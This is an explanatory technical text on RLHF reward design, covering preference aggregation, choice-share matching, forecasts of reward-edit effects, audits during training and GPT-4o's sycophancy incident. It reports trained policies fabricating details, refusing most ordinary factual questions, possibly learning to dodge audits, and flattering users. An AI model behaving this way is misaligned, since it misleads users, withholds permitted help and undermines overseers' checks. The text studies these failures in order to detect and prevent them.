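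Ordinary losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. In the example of concise and detailed answers, suppose each person gets zero utility from the answer they like less. Always giving the concise answer then averages a utility of 1.2, and always giving the detailed one averages 1.6, so the distortion is 1.33. Nash learning does no better, because it also favors the concise answer, which wins 54% of the votes.

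### From a small majority to nearly every answer

Optimization turns a slight lead in the votes into a large lead in the policy's outputs. If the reference policy gives the concise and detailed answers equally often, the odds of the concise answer over the detailed one under the KL-regularized optimum are e^(0.14/β). The table shows the effect on each group.

| β | Share of concise answers | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility |
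|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 54% | 1.07 | 1.86 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.61 | 0.77 | 1.28 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 1.89 | 0.22 | 1.22 |

The proxy reward rises from row to row while average utility falls. At β = 0.05, the minority gets the answer it strongly prefers about one time in 20. Standard GRPO's normalization makes this problem worse. With only two possible answers, a 54% majority produces the same training signal as a 99% majority.

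### What the reference policy adds

The reference policy can also suppress preferences, even when the reward model is perfect. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the trained policy with people's choice shares, meaning how often people would pick each response from the full set. Under the standard extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two options, these shares are proportional to e^r.

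In the three-response example, the choice shares for A, B and C are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The KL-regularized optimum at β = 1 gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, because it multiplies e^r by the reference probabilities. People would pick C about seven times as often as A, but the optimized policy produces the two at similar rates. At β = 1, the optimum matches the choice shares only if the reference policy gives every response the same probability.

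The mismatch grows when the reference policy strongly favors one answer. Suppose it gives one answer 99% of the time, although 73% of people prefer the other. At β = 1, the trained policy gives the preferred answer only 2.7% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives that answer 99.6% of the time, so the other 27% of people are almost ignored. A β of about 0.18 would reproduce the 73% share, but a prompt with different reference probabilities would need a different β. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one side's preferences all but vanish, preference collapse. They show that other common measures of distance from the reference policy have the same problem.

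They also compared pairs of responses that two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, wrote to the same prompts. The reference policy usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that length is one cause, since a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities and shrinks with each added token. The result is weaker as evidence about opinions because the same opinion can be worded in thousands of ways, so a low probability for one text doesn't mean that the opinion is rare.

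### A regularizer that matches choice shares

Xiao and colleagues look for a term R(π) that makes the optimal policy equal the choice shares. At the optimum, raising any response's probability slightly must bring the same benefit, so r + R(π) + π · R′(π) is the same for every response. Choice shares require r = log π plus a constant. Substituting this and integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π,

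where the constants don't affect the optimum. The policy therefore maximizes

average reward + average of −log π.

The second term is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The entropy's weight must be exactly 1. The objective is the same as one with a KL penalty, where β = 1 and the reference policy gives every possible text equal probability.

That reference policy contains no information about language, and almost all possible texts are meaningless. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under an ordinary KL penalty. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability a model assigns to each token it generates, and very high values usually mean unnatural text. Their practical version uses the entropy term only where the reference probability is at least a threshold α, and keeps the KL penalty elsewhere.

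The table shows results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1. The mismatch is the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's predicted preference between them.

| Method | Mismatch (nats) | Perplexity | Average length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Matching, α = 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.08 | 227 | 0.96 |
| Matching, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |
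| Matching, α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 10.73 | 256 | 0.56 |

The best setting reduced the mismatch by 29%. For OPT-1.3B, the largest reduction was 41%, at β = 0.1. But a mismatch of 1.57 nats is still large. A policy would have the same mismatch if it always favored responses that, by the reward model's estimate, only 21% of people would choose. Responses also more than doubled in length, and entropy fell, although the method is meant to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues compared the policies only with the reward model, so their results don't show whether people's views were better represented.

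### Should a policy reproduce choice shares?

Matching makes sense when a model's answers represent a population. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish, where a 90–10 split among customers calls for a different decision from a 20–80 split. They limit matching to prompts with no single correct answer. If 27% of people prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, there is no reason for a policy to give it 27% of the time.

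Even on matters of taste, the share of choices each response gets reflects both disagreement between people and noise in their judgements. Suppose everyone in the three-response example has the same rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and their choices vary only because they judge imperfectly. A policy that always answers C then gives everyone a reward of 2, while a policy that matches the choice shares gives everyone 1.58 on average.

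Now suppose the shares reflect real disagreement, and each person values only their favorite response. Always answering C satisfies 67% of people, while matching the shares satisfies 51%, because it more often gives people someone else's favorite. Matching gives those who want A a 9% chance of getting it, which some people may consider fairer than no chance.

Matching also depends on how many ways each answer can be phrased. If A had 100 equally good phrasings and B and C had one each, a policy that matched choice shares over texts would express A 91% of the time. Developers would have to group texts by meaning to avoid this.

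More fundamentally, one set of probabilities has to serve everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally common types of user, each of whom values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of 0.5, whether it matches choice shares or always gives the same response, while a policy that adapts to each user's type can reach 1. In the example of concise and detailed answers, giving each group its favorite yields an average utility of 2.8, compared with 1.6 for the best single answer.

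Matching choice shares is a reasonable target for simulating opinion or producing varied suggestions, but a poor one when a single person wants a single answer. A good response can sometimes serve both the majority and the minority without matching those shares. For example, one sentence about Pell Grants would take most students little time to read and could help the others a great deal.

### Scores that record disagreement

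Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of one number. One version gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and trains on

loss = −log Φ((μ₊ − μ₋) / √(s₊² + s₋²)),

where + and − mark the preferred and rejected responses and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, this spread is meant to reflect conflict in the labels, so it need not shrink as data accumulate.

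The method was tested on a dataset in which half of the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, with no labels to show the reward model which was which. The responses explained 89% and 77% of the variation in utility on the separate halves but only 53% on the combined data, so the method detected the conflict.

The reward models then scored pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. A version that estimated a probability for each of several utility levels, and scored responses by the 1st percentile of that distribution, preferred it 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Because the conflict was between two labeling goals, the experiment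 doesn't show that the method protects groups of people.

Scoring responses at a low percentile could even harm a minority, because comparisons don't set a zero point for each person. Suppose including Pell Grant information makes a response 10 units better for 20% of students and 1 unit worse for the rest. Students would vote the same way whichever response is scored as zero for everyone, but that choice changes what a cautious policy does. If leaving the information out is zero, the worst score for including it is −1, so the policy leaves it out. If including it is zero, the worst score for leaving it out is −10, so the policy includes it.

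### Protecting groups

Some methods sort people into groups, train a reward model for each, and maximize the utility of the worst-off group. In the example of concise and detailed answers, a policy trained this way would give the concise answer two thirds of the time, and both groups would get a utility of 1.33. This protects the minority from the collapse at β = 0.05, but the average utility, also 1.33, is still lower than under the reference policy.

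Finding the groups is also difficult. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying the types of people who voted requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise votes.

Brodkey and colleagues assume developers already know some of each user's groups, for instance from account settings. Their algorithm uses one vote per person to learn a single policy that can answer different users differently. It aims to ensure that no fixed mix of responses would win many more votes than the policy does within any group. They prove that, with enough data, every group gets the best possible distortion bound D, measured against the best single mix of responses for that group. If a group's members share a favorite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Groups may overlap, and adding more of them requires little extra data, but covering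 small groups requires much more. For the same accuracy, a group with 1% of users needs about ten times as many votes in total as one with 10%.

They tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped by traits such as age and coffee expertise into six overlapping groups. They simulated one vote per person from the ratings and checked the results against other people's ratings. A second test used ratings of six explanations of why the sky is blue, given by a language model playing various personas. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-off group in each run.

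| Method | Coffee | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Group-aware policy | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffee ratings, both methods that ignored groups raised average utility but left the worst-off group with lower utility than no training did. The test favored the group-aware policy because the researchers chose the groups partly by examining a reserved sample of the ratings. When group membership is unrelated to people's preferences, the policy can't guarantee any group a distortion below D.

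### Personalized rewards

A reward model could also score each response for a particular user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,830 questions, each from a different user. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed a list of points the user cared about and one that avoided them. Human raters gave the answers that followed the list about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs, and the others about 1.5. Ratings for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness were much closer, though still somewhat higher for the answers that followed the list.

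Gemini-3-Flash itself had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, at 75.9%. With the user's list, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. In the main tests, the reward models had no information about the user, so accuracy above 50% reflects points that most people would want an answer to cover.

Adding the user's past questions directly to the prompt lowered accuracy. Using a separate model to turn those questions into a list of the user's likely needs recovered the loss and often improved on the original accuracy. Reward models trained for personalization didn't generally do better than ordinary ones, though some were designed for much more history per user than they had here. Giving them a summary of the user usually helped with an 8-billion-parameter base model but had mixed effects with a smaller one.

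Benchmark accuracy also poorly predicted the quality of the resulting policies. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose among 16 responses from a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, and then to train that policy with PPO. Another language model scored the results against each user's list. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two older personalized benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. With only six reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so even the ordering of the three benchmarks is uncertain.

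The least accurate of the six reward models, InternLM2-1.8B, produced the second-best results under both methods. Two of the others, including the largest, made the PPO policy worse than it was before training. Ma and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, so overoptimization may explain some of the failures.

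## Testing a change to the reward before and during training

Benchmark accuracy is a poor predictor of the trained policy, so engineers who change a reward usually learn the effect only after a training run, which can take hundreds of GPU-hours. They can forecast the effect with less compute by using only responses from the current policy and their scores under the old and new rewards.

### A forecast from two sets of scores

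As optimization increases, mean gold reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with proxy reward. The derivation of this rule doesn't depend on what gold reward measures, so the rule also holds for any other measurable feature f of a response, such as its length. A small amount of training on a reward r therefore changes the average of f by about

κ · Cov(f, r),

where κ reflects how far training has gone. Subtracting the result for the old reward from the result for the new one gives the effect of the edit:

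κ · Cov(f, r_new − r_old).

Researchers compute this covariance within each prompt and then average over prompts. Early in training, κ grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. If the policy reaches its KL-regularized optimum, κ is 1/β.

Suppose responses A, B and C are 100, 200 and 300 words long, and the policy is already at its optimum for β = 1. An engineer then caps scores at 1, which changes them by 0, 0 and −1. The covariance between length and this change is −32 words, so the forecast is that the average response will become 32 words shorter. At the new optimum, it is 26 words shorter. The forecast is right about the direction but too large, because the covariance shrinks as C becomes rarer.

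The feature can also be the value of a response to one group of users. In the earlier example of concise and detailed answers, the pooled reward has a covariance of +0.07 with the majority's utility and −0.14 with the minority's. At β = 1, full optimization changes the two utilities by almost exactly these amounts. A team with separate ratings from each group could predict these changes before training.

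### Planted changes and a placebo

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* tested the formula on policies with 1.7 billion parameters, using four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of outside resources. It defined a feature's "price" as the average drop in score when a program deletes the feature without changing any other character.

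To change how many points the reward model gave each feature, they retrained it on 5,997 pairs, about 2,400 of which matched a response with a copy that lacked one feature. Each label was a probability. If the original model scored a response Δ points above its copy, a label of σ(Δ) preserved the gap, while σ(Δ + 4) widened it by 4 points. A placebo model used σ(Δ) for every pair, so it went through the same retraining without an intended change in scoring. They also trained eight other models with combinations of higher and lower scores for the four features.

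The researchers ran 200 steps of training from each of six starting policies, once with the placebo and once with each of the eight models, for 54 runs in all. Before the first run, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy, computed all the forecasts and finalized their analysis plan.

With two of the eight models, responses kept getting longer until 30% of them hit the length limit for one model and 48% for the other. A rule set in advance excluded these runs from the main analysis. Pairing each of the other six models with each of four features gave 24 forecasts, of which 20 had the same sign for all six starting policies. At the end of training, all 20 were right about the direction.

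A forecast based only on changes in how much each feature adds to the score also predicted all 20 directions correctly. But it explained 50% of the changes in headers, list markers and length, while the covariance forecast explained 82%. Almost all of the difference came from length, where it explained 7% of the changes and the covariance forecast explained 84%. When the researchers increased the reward for headers, longer responses that contained headers also scored higher, and a forecast that treats each feature separately doesn't account for this. The effects of the features also don't simply add up. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, but deleting all three lowered it by 0.49.

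The 82% figure uses values of κ fitted to the same runs, so it shows that the forecast got the proportions of the changes right, but not that it could have predicted their size beforehand. For a stricter test, the researchers replaced the reward model with each of three better ones, two trained on more data and one that also came from a different model family. With κ fixed from the earlier runs, the forecast explained 66% of the changes for three starting policies and got all seven stable directions right. Its worst error was on headers, which increased by more than three times the forecast amount under the model from the other family.

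The forecast also worked under GRPO once the researchers divided each score by its standard deviation within the prompt. All these tests used one small policy family and features that a program can detect.

### Why the first response doesn't depend on β

If a policy moves smoothly towards its regularized optimum, its response after t steps is roughly

Cov(f, r_new − r_old) · (1 − e^(−aβt)) / β,

where a depends on the learning rate. When t is small, the term in parentheses is close to aβt, so β cancels. The KL penalty has little effect at first because the policy has hardly moved. Later, the response levels off at the covariance divided by β.

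The researchers checked this with a reward model that increased the reward for each header and list marker. At β = 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01, the policy initially added 0.150, 0.122 and 0.137 formatting elements per step, with no clear trend. The increases leveled off at 7.4, 6.0 and 3.9 elements per response. In theory, the first should be four times the last, but it was only about twice as large. The researchers suggest that the optimizer restrains the policy, as a small extra KL penalty would. In a later test, they found such an effect after increasing the reward for a feature but not after decreasing it.

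A short trial run can show how a policy is changing, but it gives little evidence of whether the chosen β will stop that change in time.

### When the forecast expires

The researchers call the gap between standardized proxy and gold rewards "rent". Substituting rent for f forecasts whether an edit will widen that gap. The forecast ranking of the six planted edits had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. The observed ranking had reversed by then, so a 30-step trial would also have given the team the wrong ranking for later steps.

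The reversal happened again when the researchers equalized the spread of rewards and when they used GRPO. These repeats used the same six edits, so they don't show how common such reversals are. The three real upgrades kept their order throughout.

A covariance describes only the policy that produced the sample, so it can change sign during training even if no score changes, as in the example where C is convincing but wrong. In the planted experiments, late increases in rent were largest where the policy had moved furthest from its starting point, often after a cut in the price of headers. A follow-up test with equal cuts and increases again found more movement after cuts, but gold reward didn't fall with distance, so the cause of the reversal is still unclear. When the researchers recomputed the covariance after 400 steps, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled at β = 0.02 and changed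 sign at β = 0.005.

Forecasts of rent also work better than forecasts of quality. For 13 earlier fixes whose outcomes the researchers already knew, the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes at step 100 was 0.97 for rent and 0.40 for gold reward. An edit can reduce rent by lowering the proxy score without improving the responses.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, preview the whole policy by combining policies already trained on other rewards. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, its optimal policy is proportional to

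π_ref · (π₁/π_ref)^α₁ · (π₂/π_ref)^α₂ · …

Hamidieh and colleagues estimated the weights from a small scored sample. For math rewards that combined correctness with length, the preview's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's, and its average length was within 15 tokens. For rewards that weren't combinations of the old ones, they computed a coverage score, which measures how well the old policies' changes in log-probability predict the new reward. Three of 23 previews with good coverage failed, compared with 15 of 27 with poor coverage. People can read the preview's responses before training begins, but the researchers haven't tested whether the preview reveals rare side effects.

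### Audits during training

The same team's earlier study, *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, shows why developers need to check particular behaviors. Wang and colleagues trained policies on two reward models with the same accuracy, 79.8%. Policies trained on the first invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in at least 97% of tests, while those trained on the second left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the starting model. The first reward model already scored invented details well above honest admissions of uncertainty on responses written before this training.

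Neither reward model gave much more or less reward for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and such agreement didn't become more common. This fits the covariance forecast, since a feature unrelated to the reward should stay about as common as before.

To reduce rent, the researchers audited some responses during training. An audited response received

gold reward − F · max(0, rent − τ)

instead of its proxy reward, where F sets the size of the fine and τ is the level of rent that 10% of the starting policy's responses exceeded. They varied the audit rate while keeping the rate times F equal to 1. Two judge models then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's.

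| Method | Win rate over starting policy |
|---|---|
| No audit | 66.6% |
| 2% of responses, F = 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% of responses, no fine | 68.0% |
| 5% of responses, F = 20 | about 71% |
| 20% of responses, F = 5 | 71.4% |
| Audits of suspicious responses, F = 20 | 73.1% |
| Length penalty | 60.4% |
| Minimum of two reward models | 61.4% |

Frequent, mild audits worked better than rare, severe ones. Large fines probably made training noisier, because a few fined responses could dominate an update. The last two methods, both common regularizers, did worse than no intervention.

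The audits of suspicious responses checked those that the proxy scored much higher than a second reward model did. They gave the best result, but the share of responses audited rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%, and the gain per audit was about the same as with random audits. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the audit threshold. This may mean that the policy was learning to avoid audits, though chance could explain the difference from random auditing.

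A 5% audit rate would require about 15,000 trusted scores in one of these runs. Few teams could get that many from people, so a stronger model would have to do most of the audits while people check a sample of its scores.

### Rising success can hide a growing failure

An overall measure of success can improve while one kind of failure becomes more common. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. One reward came from Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images, and another from the simulator's record of whether the robot had finished the task.

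| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Corrected Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% |

On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

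Robometer had passed the usual accuracy check. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, because most failed attempts made little progress and were easy to recognize. It scored a random success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

For a yes-or-no feature that occurs with probability p, the covariance with the reward is

p · (mean reward with the feature − overall mean reward).

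Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Both covariances are therefore positive, and the formula predicts that both outcomes will become more common. Training can replace low-scoring attempts with either outcome.

Sometimes an outcome's mean score should be compared with that of the outcome it replaces, rather than with the overall mean. In a stacking task, the policy chose between two cubes by their position, so stacking the wrong cube directly replaced stacking the right one. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the mean scores of those two outcomes and correctly predicted that wrong stacks would increase in only one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

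The check's predictions were right in all nine studies, and seven of the predictions were made before training. The check requires labels for 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, while one training run involves 5,040 attempts. People could provide the labels by watching videos. The corrected reward in the table is computed by moving objects not named in the instruction back to their original positions in the simulator and scoring the new images. Gentler optimization would only have slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures.

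### When a good verifier appears to get worse

Developers sometimes use several verifiers, each checking one requirement. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a verifier's measured accuracy can fall because the policy has improved.

Suppose a math response succeeds only if its answer is both correct and in the right format, and a perfect verifier checks only the format. Let q be the share of failed responses that have the right format. The verifier scores a success above every failure with the wrong format, and it ties with the rest. Counting ties as half, it ranks a random success above a random failure with probability

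(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2.

In their math experiment, training raised q from 0.16 to 0.96, so a perfect format verifier's score would fall from 0.92 to 0.52, close to guessing. The actual verifier's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, while the policy's success rate rose from 30% to 65%. The verifier still ranked successes above wrongly formatted responses 99.5% of the time.

A developer who saw only the falling score might make the verifier worse by retraining it on the latest responses. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this kind of retraining on designs for software that processes heart signals, using verifiers that checked time and memory limits. Verifiers that had perfectly separated the original policy's valid designs from its invalid ones scored between 0.52 and 0.91 after being retrained on whether the whole design succeeded.

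In one of four settings, the verifiers' accuracy dropped sharply even with correct labels for the time and memory limits, because the improved policy produced too few violations for the verifiers to learn from. Mixing in correctly labeled designs from the original policy preserved their accuracy. Reward models could have a similar problem if developers retrain them only on the latest policy's responses.

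### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and three days later it began withdrawing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company calls this an early assessment and doesn't give the measurements behind it.

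OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it wasn't independent of the new reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert suggests that the feedback reward dominated because reinforcement learning favors whichever objective is easiest to raise.

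OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behavior block a launch. Earlier that week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The covariance forecast suggests that testing each change alone may not be enough. Covariances add, so several edits that each slightly favor agreement can together produce a large shift. A team should therefore test the combined reward. Even that test wouldn't have covered all of OpenAI's update, which also changed the training data and the use of memory.

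*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how to test whether a reward favors agreeing with users' mistakes. For each prompt containing a mistake, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

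Comparing average scores is reliable only when optimization is weak. For any β, Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher for agreeing responses than for corrections. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and 1% score 10. Corrections have the higher average score, but agreement still becomes more common if β is below about 2.6. A sample of 64 agreeing responses would contain none of the high-scoring ones 53% of the time, so a small test could easily miss the problem.

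### A procedure for testing a change

These results suggest the following order of work. The numbers come from small experiments and are starting points only.

1. **List the behaviors that matter before looking at any scores.** Include harmful ones, such as agreeing with a false claim, and write prompts that make them likely. If ratings from different groups of users are available, keep them separate.
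2. **Compute the covariances.** Sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy. Score them with the old reward and with the complete new one, scaled as they will be in training. Calculate how the difference varies with each behavior and with an independent measure of quality. For specific failures, also compare their scores with those of the responses they could replace, and have people read the highest-scoring responses.
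3. **Fix the reward if the forecast is bad.** Raising β limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't correct the direction. If the forecast is good, start one run with the new reward and a control run with the old one from the same checkpoint.
4. **Track more than the reward.** Record the KL divergence, the spread of scores within each prompt and the rate of each listed behavior. Give a random sample of responses to a stronger judge throughout training, and have people check some of its verdicts.
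5. **Recompute the covariances at checkpoints.** In the planted experiments, the ranking of edits by rent reversed somewhere between steps 30 and 200, so one check at the start wouldn't have been enough.
6. **Collect new human labels when the evidence conflicts.** This could mean that a covariance has changed sign, that the proxy is rising while independent quality stalls, or that expert testers object to responses that score well. Label a random sample of current responses along with some of the highest-scoring ones. Keep older failures in the training data, then retrain the reward model and test it from the first step.
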